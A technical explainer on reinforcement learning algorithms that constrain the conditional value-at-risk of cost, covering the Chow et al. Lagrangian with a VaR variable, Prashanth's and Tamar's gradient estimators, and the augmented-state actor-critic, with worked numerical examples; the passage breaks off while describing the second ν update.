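# Policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms that constrain the tail of the cost distribution

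## Background: policies, costs and the tail of a cost distribution

Risk-constrained reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, to perform well while keeping its rare, large losses under a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward or cost after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour with a better average. An average can look acceptable even when one run in ten ends in a crash. Risk-constrained methods therefore limit the upper tail of the cost distribution, most often through the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a fixed share of runs, those with the highest costs. CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to optimise it for portfolios of stocks and bonds. They noted that the method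 would also work for percentiles outside finance.

### Policies, critics and advantages

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. A policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. The policy parameters θ are the numbers that determine those probabilities; in deep reinforcement learning, they are the weights of a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state or a time-out. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) assume that every episode ends within some fixed number of steps under any policy, reasoning that practitioners impose time-outs anyway.

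In the constrained problem each step carries two costs. One counts towards performance and the other towards safety, or whatever else needs a limit. Adding them up over an episode gives two totals, the objective cost G and the constraint cost J:

G = C(x₀, a₀) + γ C(x₁, a₁) + γ² C(x₂, a₂) + …

J = D(x₀, a₀) + γ D(x₁, a₁) + γ² D(x₂, a₂) + …

Here xₖ and aₖ are the state and action at step k, C and D are the two step costs, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later costs less weight. Deep-learning papers usually maximise a reward instead of minimising G, which only flips a sign. Because the policy and the environment both involve chance, J varies between runs of the same policy, so a constraint on J must limit some feature of its distribution.

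Policy gradient methods improve θ directly, by estimating how the expected cost changes with it:

∇E[G] = E[ G · Σₖ ∇ log μ(aₖ | xₖ; θ) ]

Here μ(a | x; θ) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state x, and each ∇ log μ term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. A step against the gradient makes the actions of high-cost episodes less likely relative to those of low-cost ones. The environment's transition probabilities do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on θ, so the agent can estimate the gradient from episodes without a model of the environment.

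These estimates are noisy, especially when episodes are long. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by also learning a critic, a function that predicts the future cost from a given state; the policy is called the actor. The algorithm uses the critic's predictions to compute each action's advantage, which is the expected cost after taking that action minus the expected cost of following the policy from the same state. Because lower cost is better, an action with a negative advantage is better than the policy's usual choice. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, is a widely used deep actor-critic method. It reuses each batch of experience for several gradient steps, and it clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each action so that moving the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 does not improve the objective further.

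### Limits on average cost

The most common constraint in this literature is the mean-cost constraint, E[J] ≤ β, where β is the cost limit. An MDP with limits of this kind is a constrained MDP, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat it as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. The usual way to solve it is to fold the constraint into the objective through a Lagrangian:

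L(θ, λ) = E[G] + λ (E[J] − β), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how heavily L penalizes cost above the limit. The algorithm updates θ to lower L and changes λ by a small step proportional to E[J] − β. If β is 6 and the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 8, a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 0.2. If the average is 4, λ falls by 0.2, but never below zero.

The mean is convenient because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For a fixed λ, E[G] + λE[J] is the expected total of a single per-step cost, C + λD, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can minimise. When the model is known and small enough, linear programming gives an exact solution, because the objective and the constraint are both linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that risk measures such as CVaR often break this linear structure.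 The average over the worst fifth of episodes depends on the total cost of each episode, and no fixed per-step cost adds up to it.

Two mean-cost methods are standard baselines for the deep algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian applies PPO to the penalised reward and updates the multiplier as just described. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, avoids a slowly learned multiplier. At each update it approximates the reward and the mean cost around the current policy, then looks for the best policy that meets the cost limit and stays inside a trust region, a bound on how far the action probabilities may move in one update. If no step within the trust region would meet the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

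### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Suppose a policy runs for ten episodes with constraint costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 10, and treat these as the whole distribution, each with probability one tenth. The mean is 3.1, so the policy satisfies a mean-cost limit of 6, even though two of the ten episodes had costs of 8 and 10.

The value-at-risk (VaR) at confidence level α is the smallest number z for which P(J ≤ z) ≥ α. At α = 0.8 it is 4, since eight of the ten costs are 4 or less. The CVaR at the same level is the average cost over the worst 1−α share of episodes. Here that is the worst two, so the CVaR is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, and the policy violates a CVaR limit of 6. A second policy with nine episodes at cost 3 and one at cost 4 also has a mean of 3.1, but its CVaR is 3.5. Both policies satisfy the mean limit by the same margin, but only the second satisfies the CVaR limit.

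VaR shows where the tail begins, but not how large the costs in it are. If the worst episode in the first example had cost 100 instead of 10, the VaR would still be 4, while the CVaR would rise from 9 to 54. A chance constraint, P(J ≥ β) ≤ 1−α, similarly limits how often costs reach β, but not how far they exceed it. The first policy just satisfies this constraint with β = 6 and α = 0.8 in both the original and the altered example, because exactly two episodes in ten cost at least 6. Chow and colleagues consider the chance constraint particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and prefer CVaR for financial problems where an unlikely loss may still be very large.

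CVaR also has mathematical advantages over VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev recall that the VaR of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, and that VaR as a function of the portfolio can have many local minima, which makes it hard to optimise. CVaR has neither defect when losses are convex in the decision, as portfolio losses are. The total cost of a neural-network policy is generally not convex in θ, so the optimisation advantage mostly does not carry over to reinforcement learning. CVaR is also never smaller than VaR, so any policy with a CVaR under β also has a VaR under β.

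Several papers, including Prashanth's *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), instead define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. On the ten costs this gives (4 + 8 + 10)/3, or about 7.33, because the average includes the episode exactly at the VaR, which expands the tail to three tenths of the episodes. The two definitions agree if the cost has zero probability of exactly equaling the VaR, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) state in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper avoided the problem by assuming continuous losses, and their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete ones. The difference matters here because the cost in many safety benchmarks is a count of unsafe steps, and many episodes share the same value.

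The notation is also confusing. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level, while some later authors use α for the share of episodes in the tail. In one sentence, Chow and colleagues describe CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, but their formula averages the worst (1−α)-fraction.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR straight from the definition takes two steps, first finding the VaR and then averaging what lies beyond it. During learning this is awkward, because the VaR moves every time the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced the two steps with one minimisation over an auxiliary number ν:

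CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) }

where (J − ν)⁺ is the amount by which J exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. On the ten costs at α = 0.8 the expression takes these values:

| ν | Costs above ν | Sum of the excesses | Average over ten episodes | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all eight non-zero costs | 31 | 3.1 | 0 + 15.5 = 15.5 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 3 + 6.5 = 9.5 |
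| 4 | 8, 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 6 | 8, 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

The minimum is 9, the CVaR. Raising ν slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(J > ν)/(1−α). The expression therefore falls while more than a share 1−α of episodes lies above ν, and rises once fewer do. It stops falling at the VaR, where exactly a share 1−α lies above ν. There it equals the VaR plus the average amount by which the tail costs exceed it, which is the average of the tail. In the example, exactly two episodes lie above ν when ν is at least 4 and less than 8, so the expression equals 9 for every ν from 4 to 8. The VaR is 4, the smallest of these minimizers.

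Evaluating the expression at the wrong ν can only overstate the CVaR, so to show that a policy satisfies CVaR ≤ β, it is enough to find any ν at which the expression is at or below β. An algorithm can therefore treat ν as one more variable and adjust it together with θ and λ, as the original risk-constrained algorithms do. The expression is also convex in ν, so for a fixed policy every local minimum is a global one. This remains true when the expectation is replaced with an average over sampled episodes, as in the table.

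Tail data are scarce even with this formula. At α = 0.95, only about five episodes in a batch of 100 have costs beyond the VaR, and the algorithm has to estimate the severity of the tail from those five. Prashanth notes that estimation takes longer as α approaches 1, and adds a form of importance sampling, which draws rare outcomes more often and then reweights them. Standard importance sampling would need the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent does not know, so his version is a heuristic that uses only the policy's action probabilities.

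### The algorithms before 2018

The risk-constrained algorithms developed from earlier ones for average cost. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) proposed the first actor-critic method for constrained MDPs, for long-run average costs and with a separate table entry for every state. Its convergence analysis uses updates that run at different speeds and the envelope theorem, a result from economics about how an optimal value changes with a parameter. *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, 2012) kept the average-cost setting but replaced the table with function approximation, which lets similar states share what the critic learns. According to *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar,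 2023), constrained methods of this type need three speeds, with the critic fastest, the policy slower and the multiplier slowest. *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar and Jain, 2014) introduced a CVaR constraint, giving an offline algorithm and a sketch of a learning variant with two speeds. Prashanth observes that this work needs a strong separability assumption on the cost function. His paper from the same year dropped that assumption and put the limit on a separate constraint cost, as J is here. It gave one algorithm that runs at four speeds and another that replaces the faster estimates with batches of episodes. Chow and Ghavamzadeh, also in 2014, derived both policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms, but limited the CVaR of the same cost whose mean they minimised. The 2018 journal version, with Lucas Janson and Marco Pavone as additional authors, separated the two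 costs and added chance constraints.

### The benchmark tasks

Researchers test the deep versions of these algorithms mostly on two families of simulated tasks. The first is locomotion in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls the joints of a body such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah or the four-legged Ant, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. These tasks have no safety cost, so researchers add one, for example for entering a forbidden region. The physics is deterministic, so episodes differ only through small random changes to the starting position and the policy's own randomness, unless researchers add more noise. The second family is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In their navigation tasks, a small robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, and each step in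 a hazard usually adds a cost of 1. Task names list the robot, the job and the difficulty, so SafetyPointGoal1 is the simple "point" robot heading for a goal at level 1. The layout changes between episodes, and a policy with a low average cost can still incur a high cost when hazards block the direct route. Safety-Gymnasium also has velocity tasks, which use the MuJoCo bodies and add a cost for every step above a speed threshold, so the reward for running fast conflicts with the cost limit.

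## The Lagrangian with a VaR variable, and the policy gradient algorithm built on it

The problem that Chow and colleagues solve is:

minimise E[G] over θ, subject to CVaR(J) ≤ β

They replace the CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, written H below, and let the algorithm choose ν together with the policy:

minimise E[G] over θ and ν, subject to H(θ, ν) ≤ β

where H(θ, ν) = ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α)

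### Why a free ν leaves the solution unchanged

Suppose first that a policy θ satisfies CVaR(J) ≤ β, and let ν be the VaR of its constraint cost. At that ν, H equals the CVaR, so the pair (θ, ν) satisfies the new constraint. E[G] does not depend on ν, so it is the same for the pair as for θ. The best E[G] in the new problem is therefore no higher than in the original one.

Now suppose that a pair (θ, ν) satisfies H(θ, ν) ≤ β. H is at least the CVaR for every ν, so CVaR(J) ≤ H(θ, ν) ≤ β, and θ satisfies the original constraint with the same E[G]. The best E[G] in the original problem is therefore no higher than in the new one. The two optimal values are thus equal, and a policy that solves either problem solves the other.

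In the ten-episode example, the policy's CVaR at α = 0.8 is 9. This meets a limit of 9.5, and every ν from 3 to 9 gives an H of at most 9.5. It exceeds a limit of 6, and no ν brings H down to 6.

The argument depends on the direction of the inequality. If the constraint required a CVaR of at least β, a free ν would not enforce it, because a large enough ν makes H exceed β for any policy.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh took the equivalence from a theorem of Rockafellar and Uryasev. In finance, *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, by Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, extended the technique to problems with CVaR constraints, such as maximising expected returns under a CVaR limit.

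### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

Folding the new constraint into the objective gives the Lagrangian:

L(ν, θ, λ) = E[G] + λ ( ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − β ), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for a local saddle point, where no nearby pair (θ, ν) lowers L and no other λ raises it. Chow and colleagues cite a standard theorem that the policy at such a point is locally optimal for the constrained problem. H cannot be above β at the saddle point, because a larger λ would then raise L. If H is below β, λ must be zero, because otherwise a smaller λ would raise L. The penalty term is therefore zero in either case, and L equals E[G]. Any nearby pair that respects the limit has a penalty of zero or less, so its E[G] is at least as large as its L, which is at least as large as L at the saddle point. Therefore, no nearby pair that respects the limit has a lower E[G].

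### The three gradients

To reach a saddle point, the algorithm moves θ and ν downhill on L and moves λ uphill.

For θ, hold ν and λ fixed. The only part of L that then depends on the policy is the expected value of one number per episode, G + λ(J − ν)⁺/(1 − α). The likelihood-ratio method behind ordinary policy gradients applies to any such number, including one that depends on the total cost of the episode:

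∇θ L = E[ z · ( G + λ/(1 − α) · (J − ν) · 1{J ≥ ν} ) ]

Here z is the sum of ∇ log μ(aₖ | xₖ; θ) over the episode, and 1{J ≥ ν} equals 1 if the episode's cost is at least ν and 0 otherwise.

For ν, consider one episode. Raising ν slightly lowers (J − ν)⁺ by the same amount if J is above ν, and has no effect if J is below it. At J = ν the function has a kink, and any slope between −1 and 0 is a valid subgradient, the substitute for a derivative at a kink. Chow and colleagues use −1, which counts the episode as part of the tail:

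∂ν L = λ ( 1 − P(J ≥ ν) / (1 − α) )

(The paper's appendix labels this choice q = 0, but the formula corresponds to q = 1.) When more than a share 1 − α of episodes cost ν or more, the expression is negative and the descent step raises ν. The step lowers ν when fewer do. The whole expression is multiplied by λ, so ν stops changing when λ is zero. If the policy stays well within its limit, λ can fall to zero and ν can become out of date as the policy changes.

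The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the third gradient is simply the amount by which the constraint is exceeded:

∇λ L = ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − β = H(θ, ν) − β

If ν is out of date, H is larger than the policy's CVaR, so λ rises more than it should. This error makes the algorithm more cautious, and ν starts moving again once λ is positive.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes as input a parameterized policy, a confidence level α, a limit β, starting values for θ, ν and λ, and a ceiling λ_max on the multiplier. Each round has four steps.

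1. Run the current policy for N episodes from the starting state. For each episode i, record the totals Gᵢ and Jᵢ and the sum zᵢ.
2. Update the VaR variable: ν ← Γ[ ν − ζ₃ ( λ − λ/((1 − α)N) · Σᵢ 1{Jᵢ ≥ ν} ) ]
3. Update the policy: θ ← Γ[ θ − ζ₂ · (1/N) · Σᵢ zᵢ ( Gᵢ + λ/(1 − α) · (Jᵢ − ν) · 1{Jᵢ ≥ ν} ) ]
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← Γ[ λ + ζ₁ ( ν − β + 1/((1 − α)N) · Σᵢ (Jᵢ − ν)⁺ ) ]

All three updates use the values of ν, θ and λ from the start of the round. The step sizes ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ shrink at different rates, so that ν moves fastest and λ slowest. The convergence proof relies on this ordering. The steps are the same as in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's earlier algorithm, apart from the second cost.

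Γ is a projection, which moves a value outside its permitted range to the nearest point inside. The range for ν is −D_max/(1 − γ) to D_max/(1 − γ), where D_max is the largest possible constraint cost of one step. No episode's total constraint cost can exceed D_max/(1 − γ), so the range always contains the true VaR. With D_max = 1 and γ = 0.98, for example, it runs from −50 to 50. For θ, the range is a bounded convex set that the user picks, and a set that is too small may exclude good policies. For λ, it is the interval from 0 to λ_max.

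The multiplier needed to enforce the limit may be larger than the ceiling λ_max. So once λ has settled, the algorithm checks whether it is within a small tolerance of λ_max. If it is, the constraint was probably still pushing λ up, so the algorithm doubles λ_max and resumes the updates. Otherwise it stops and returns the parameters. Chow and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. If no policy could meet the limit, H would always exceed β, and λ would keep rising to each new ceiling.

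### One round on the ten-cost example

The same ten episodes form one batch, so N = 10. Let ν = 3, λ = 2, β = 6 and α = 0.8, so 1/(1 − α) = 5.

| Cost J | Counts towards the ν update | Excess over ν | Penalty weight on θ, λ/(1 − α) × excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | yes | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 7 | 70 |

Four of the ten episodes cost 3 or more, so the ν gradient is 2 − 2 × 5 × 0.4 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, ν rises from 3 to 3.2. The costs above ν exceed it by a total of 13, or 1.3 averaged over all ten episodes, so the λ gradient is 3 − 6 + 5 × 1.3 = 3.5. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 2 to 2.035. The true CVaR is 9, which is 3 above the limit. The λ gradient is 0.5 larger than that because ν is too low.

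For θ, each episode's zᵢ is weighted by Gᵢ plus the penalty weight in the last column. The three highest-cost episodes get penalty weights of 10, 50 and 70. A mean-cost Lagrangian with the same λ would give each episode a penalty weight of 2J, so all eight episodes with a non-zero cost would contribute to the penalty, and the largest weight would be 20.

If the policy barely changed, later rounds would keep raising ν until it passed 4. Only two episodes in ten would then cost ν or more, so the ν gradient would be zero and ν would stop changing. Any ν above 4 and up to 8 would be equally good, since H is 9 throughout that range. The value of ν still affects the θ update, though. With λ = 2, the episodes costing 8 and 10 have weights of about 40 and 60 when ν is just above 4, but 0 and 20 when ν is 8. The weights differ because the CVaR has a kink at this policy. Making the episode that costs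 8 slightly rarer lowers the CVaR, while making it slightly more common, by taking probability from lower-cost episodes, leaves the CVaR unchanged. Such kinks can occur whenever costs are discrete.

### Why the penalty gradient is noisy

In the example, seven of the ten episodes add nothing to the penalty on θ. At α = 0.95 the tail contains an even smaller share of episodes, and the factor 1/(1 − α) rises from 5 to 20.

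An episode lands in the tail with probability of about 1 − α, and its weight then carries a factor of 1/(1 − α), so the two effects cancel on average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, for this estimator, the true gradient therefore does not grow as the tail share shrinks. The noise does grow, because it depends on the square of the weight, and the tail probability only partly offsets the resulting factor of 1/(1 − α)². For an idealised version of the estimator that uses the exact VaR, *BCPPO* (2026) shows that the mean squared error is at most a constant divided by N(1 − α), where N is the number of episodes. Moving from α = 0.8 to α = 0.95 therefore takes four times as many episodes to keep the same bound. Chow and colleagues set N to 1,000,000 in their advertising experiment.

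Papers on maximising the CVaR of reward, with no separate objective, describe a more severe version of the problem. The usual method there keeps only the worst share of episodes and discards the rest. *Return Capping* (2025) attributes very poor sample efficiency to this, along with the policy's inability to learn from its best runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that training on only the worst outcomes can slow learning considerably. The constrained algorithm discards less, because every episode still contributes its objective cost G. But the six episodes with the lowest J in the example receive no direct credit for keeping J low, because the penalty only discourages what happened in the episodes with high J.

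The penalty can also vanish entirely. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes tasks in which the agent keeps failing in the same way, so all the worst episodes have the same return and the CVaR gradient is zero. The Lagrangian version has the same weakness. Suppose a time-out caps the cost at 10, three episodes in ten reach the cap, and the other seven cost nothing. At α = 0.8, both the VaR and the CVaR are 10. With ν at 10, no episode's cost exceeds ν, so the penalty adds nothing to the θ gradient. The λ gradient is the CVaR minus its limit, 10 − 6 = 4, so λ keeps growing without affecting θ. Cutting the failures from three in ten to two in ten would leave the CVaR at 10, but the mean cost would fall from 3 to 2, so a mean-cost constraint would reflect the improvement.

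### Prashanth's algorithms

Prashanth puts the CVaR itself in the Lagrangian, without a free ν, and estimates it with separate running averages. His first algorithm updates after every episode. It tracks the VaR with an estimate v:

v ← v − ζ ( 1 − 1{J ≥ v} / (1 − α) )

At α = 0.8, an episode that costs v or more raises the estimate by 4ζ, and one that costs less lowers it by ζ. These changes balance on average when one episode in five costs v or more. This is the ν update without the factor λ, so the estimate keeps adjusting as the policy changes, even when the constraint is inactive.

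A slower running average then estimates the CVaR from the quantity v + (J − v)⁺/(1 − α), and λ rises when that average is above the limit and falls when it is below. A single episode gives only a very rough estimate of the CVaR. With v = 3 on the ten costs, seven episodes give a value of 3 and the others give 8, 28 and 38, for an average of 9.5. The running average adds a fourth update speed to the three in Chow and colleagues' algorithm.

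Prashanth's pseudocode does not match his own gradient formula. It weights each tail episode by the running average cost minus the VaR estimate, whereas the formula uses that episode's own cost instead of the average. On the ten costs, the pseudocode would give a weight of 3.1 − 4 = −0.9. The negative sign would make high-cost episodes more likely, so an implementation should follow the formula. The same line of pseudocode also omits the factor 1/(1 − α), but this matters less because λ can settle at a higher value to compensate, five times higher when α = 0.8.

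The batches of episodes in Prashanth's second algorithm must grow as training goes on, because with a constant batch size the bias in the CVaR and gradient estimates would never disappear. Chow and colleagues can keep the batch size N constant because their algorithm fixes ν before it draws the batch, so all three sample averages are unbiased for that ν. They present this as the main novelty of the algorithm. Prashanth's paper proves asymptotic convergence but has no experiments. A later survey, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018), includes the CVaR-constrained scheme as one of its cases.

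### Tamar and colleagues' CVaR gradient

The gradient formula in Prashanth's paper comes from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. They maximise the CVaR of a reward and impose no constraint. In the notation for costs, their formula is:

∇θ CVaR(J) = E[ z · (J − VaR) | J ≥ VaR ]

Tamar and colleagues differentiate the CVaR directly, without an auxiliary ν. Changing θ affects the average over the tail by making episodes inside it more or less likely and by moving its boundary. The tail must keep a total probability of 1 − α, so the boundary's movement must offset the change in probability inside. They can therefore account for the boundary effect by subtracting the VaR from each cost. If J is continuous and ν equals the VaR, the penalty part of the Lagrangian's θ gradient is λ times this CVaR gradient.

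It is easy to forget to subtract the VaR, because in ordinary policy gradients subtracting a constant from the cost does not change the expected gradient, since z averages to zero over all episodes. Within the tail, z generally does not average to zero, so the constant matters, and only the VaR gives the correct gradient. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary estimator to the worst episodes, with nothing subtracted, can produce an arbitrarily large error.

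Their algorithm sorts the N outcomes in each batch, finds the percentile and averages over the episodes beyond it. The percentile comes from the same episodes as the average, which biases the gradient by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N. The batches therefore have to grow here too, though slowly. One schedule that satisfies the theory uses a step size of 1/i and (log i)⁴ episodes at update i, which is about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update.

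Chow and Ghavamzadeh criticised an early version of Tamar and colleagues' work because it covered only continuous losses, used a biased VaR estimate, could not learn step by step and had no convergence proof. The 2015 version includes a proof, and its algorithm needs only one learning rate. Tamar and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods with several learning rates, where the slowest determines how long convergence takes. For discrete rewards, they suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to the total reward.

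Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with a modified score that gave 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once. With CVaR taken over the worst 5% of games and batches of 1,000 games, their policy had a lower average score than standard policy gradient but a higher CVaR. It avoided building deep wells, which can score highly when filled but raise the board. In a run with the worst 1% and batches of 200, only about two games per batch fell in the tail, and importance sampling made convergence more than twice as fast. They regard adding a CVaR constraint as a straightforward extension by penalty methods, since the main thing it requires is the gradient estimate.

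## The actor-critic version and its extra state variable

The policy gradient algorithm learns only from complete episodes and weights every action in an episode by the same total cost. A critic would normally reduce the resulting noise by predicting the future cost from each state. This works for the objective cost G. The CVaR penalty, λ(J − ν)⁺/(1 − α), is harder to predict because it depends on the cost of the whole episode, including the cost incurred before the current state.

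Suppose that γ = 1, ν = 3, λ = 2 and α = 0.8, and that two episodes reach the same state x, the first with an accumulated cost of 0 and the second with 3. Each then incurs a further cost of 2. The first episode ends with a total cost of 2 and no penalty, while the second ends with a total of 5 and a penalty of 2 × 2/0.2 = 20. A critic whose only input is x must make the same prediction for both. If the two cases are equally common, its best prediction of the penalty is 10, which is wrong for both episodes.

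The difficulty arises because the constraint applies to the total cost. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) instead studies the CVaR of single-step cost. For a fixed ν, the amount by which each step's cost exceeds ν is then a per-step cost, which an ordinary critic can add up.

### The augmented state

Chow and colleagues solve the problem by adding a number s to the state, so that the policy and the critic both take the pair (x, s) as input. It tracks how much of the allowance ν is left. At the start of an episode, s = ν. After a step with constraint cost D, it becomes

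s′ = (s − D)/γ

Each step still adds its objective cost C(x, a). When the episode reaches its terminal state, there is one extra cost:

λ(−s)⁺/(1 − α)

This is zero if some of the allowance is left, and proportional to the overspend if not. An episode with step costs of 2, 0 and 3 shows how s changes when ν = 3:

| Step | Constraint cost D | s after the step, γ = 1 | s after the step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
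| Start | – | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −1.96 |

With γ = 1, λ = 2 and α = 0.8, the final cost is 2 × 2/0.2 = 20. The episode-level formula gives the same answer, since J = 5 exceeds ν by 2. With γ = 0.9, J is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.43, which exceeds ν by 1.43. The final cost comes three steps into the episode, so it is discounted by 0.9³ = 0.729, and 0.729 × 1.96 = 1.43. Dividing by γ at each step exactly cancels this discount.

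The division also means that the policy does not need the time step as an input. At step k, the remaining cost, including the penalty, equals γᵏ times the cost of a new episode that starts in the current state with allowance s. The factor γᵏ is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best.

The total cost of an episode in the augmented problem is G + λ(J − ν)⁺/(1 − α). Its expected value from the start, V(x₀, ν), is therefore the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the policy:

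L = V(x₀, ν) + λ(ν − β)

V satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(x, s) = Σₐ μ(a | x, s; θ) [ C(x, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, (s − D(x, a))/γ) ]

Here P(x′ | x, a) is the environment's transition probability, and at the terminal state V equals the final cost λ(−s)⁺/(1 − α). For fixed ν and λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a larger state, so standard methods for learning a critic apply.

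Adding s can greatly enlarge the state space. If each step costs 0 or 1 and γ = 1, s can take at most 21 values after 20 steps. With γ below 1, the timing of each cost matters too, and s can take up to 2²⁰ values, or about a million. The set is still finite, as the convergence proof requires, but for long episodes it is too large to store in a table. The value of s itself can also become very large. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, an unused allowance of 10 grows to about 230,000, so s would need some rescaling before it goes into a neural network.

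### The updates at each step

The linear critic in Chow and colleagues' second algorithm predicts V(x, s) as v·φ(x, s), where φ is a fixed list of features and v is a list of learned weights. The final cost is zero for positive s and rises linearly as s falls below zero, so a feature proportional to s cannot represent the bend at zero. In their optimal stopping experiment, Chow and colleagues used 1,024 radial basis functions as features, each of which responds to one region of the state space.

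At every step, the algorithm draws an action from μ(a | x, s; θ), observes the costs and the next pair (x′, s′), and then makes these updates:

1. Compute the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the amount by which the outcome of the step was worse than the critic predicted: δ = cost of the step + γ v·φ(x′, s′) − v·φ(x, s)
2. Update the critic: v ← v + ζ₄ δ φ(x, s)
3. Update the policy: θ ← Γ[ θ − ζ₂/(1 − γ) · δ ∇ log μ(a | x, s; θ) ]
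4. Update the multiplier: λ ← Γ[ λ + ζ₁ ( ν − β + 1{x is terminal} · (−s)⁺/((1 − α)(1 − γ)) ) ]

The VaR variable ν has its own update, which comes in two versions. The step sizes are set so that the critic updates fastest, then ν, then θ, then λ, an ordering used in the convergence proof. Each new episode starts from (x₀, ν) with the latest ν.

The TD error replaces the total episode cost that weighted every action in the policy gradient algorithm. Take the last step of the example with γ = 1, where s falls from 1 to −2, and suppose that its objective cost is zero. If the critic predicts 8 before the step and 20 after it, then δ = 0 + 20 − 8 = 12, and the policy update makes that action less likely. The same action taken with s = 5 would leave s at 2, and there would be no final cost. If the critic had predicted 1 beforehand and 0 afterwards, δ would be −1 and the action would become slightly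 more likely. The policy can learn to treat the two situations differently because s is one of its inputs. (The arithmetic uses γ = 1 for simplicity, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the policy update requires γ below 1.)

Each step provides much less information for updating the multiplier. Until the episode ends, the multiplier's gradient estimate is just ν − β. With ν = 3 and β = 6, every step before the last lowers λ by 3ζ₁, however dangerous the situation has become, and only the final step can raise it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this may undermine the purpose of step-by-step updates.

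### Two ways to update ν

The derivative of L with respect to ν is λ plus the slope of V(x₀, s) at s = ν. The first version of the algorithm reads this slope off the critic. It asks for the predicted cost of starting with slightly more allowance and with slightly less, and takes the difference:

ν ← Γ[ ν − ζ₃ ( λ + v·[φ(x₀, ν + Δ) − φ(x₀, ν − Δ)]/(2Δ) ) ]

The method is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It is mainly used for problems with many parameters, which it perturbs all at once. For a single parameter like ν, it amounts to an ordinary finite difference.

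On the ten-cost example with ν = 3, λ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the average excess is 1.15 over 3.5 and 1.5 over 2.5. A perfect critic would estimate the penalty as 11.5 at ν = 3.5 and 15 at ν = 2.5. The slope between them is −3.5, so the gradient would be 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. The batch algorithm gave −2 for the same data because one episode costs exactly 3, which puts a kink at ν = 3. Both values are valid subgradients there.

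This version can update everything at every step, without waiting for an episode to finish. However, it needs the critic to be accurate at two nearby points, and dividing by 2Δ magnifies any error. If the two predictions in the example were each off by 1 in opposite directions, the estimated gradient could change from −1.5 to 0.5, and ν would fall when it should rise. Changing ν mid-episode also makes the current s inconsistent with the new value, because s started from the old one.

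The second version, which the authors call semi-trajectory-based, waits for the terminal state and then checks the sign of s:

ν ← Γ[ ν − ζ₃ ( λ − λ/(1 − α) · 1{s ≤ 0} ) ]

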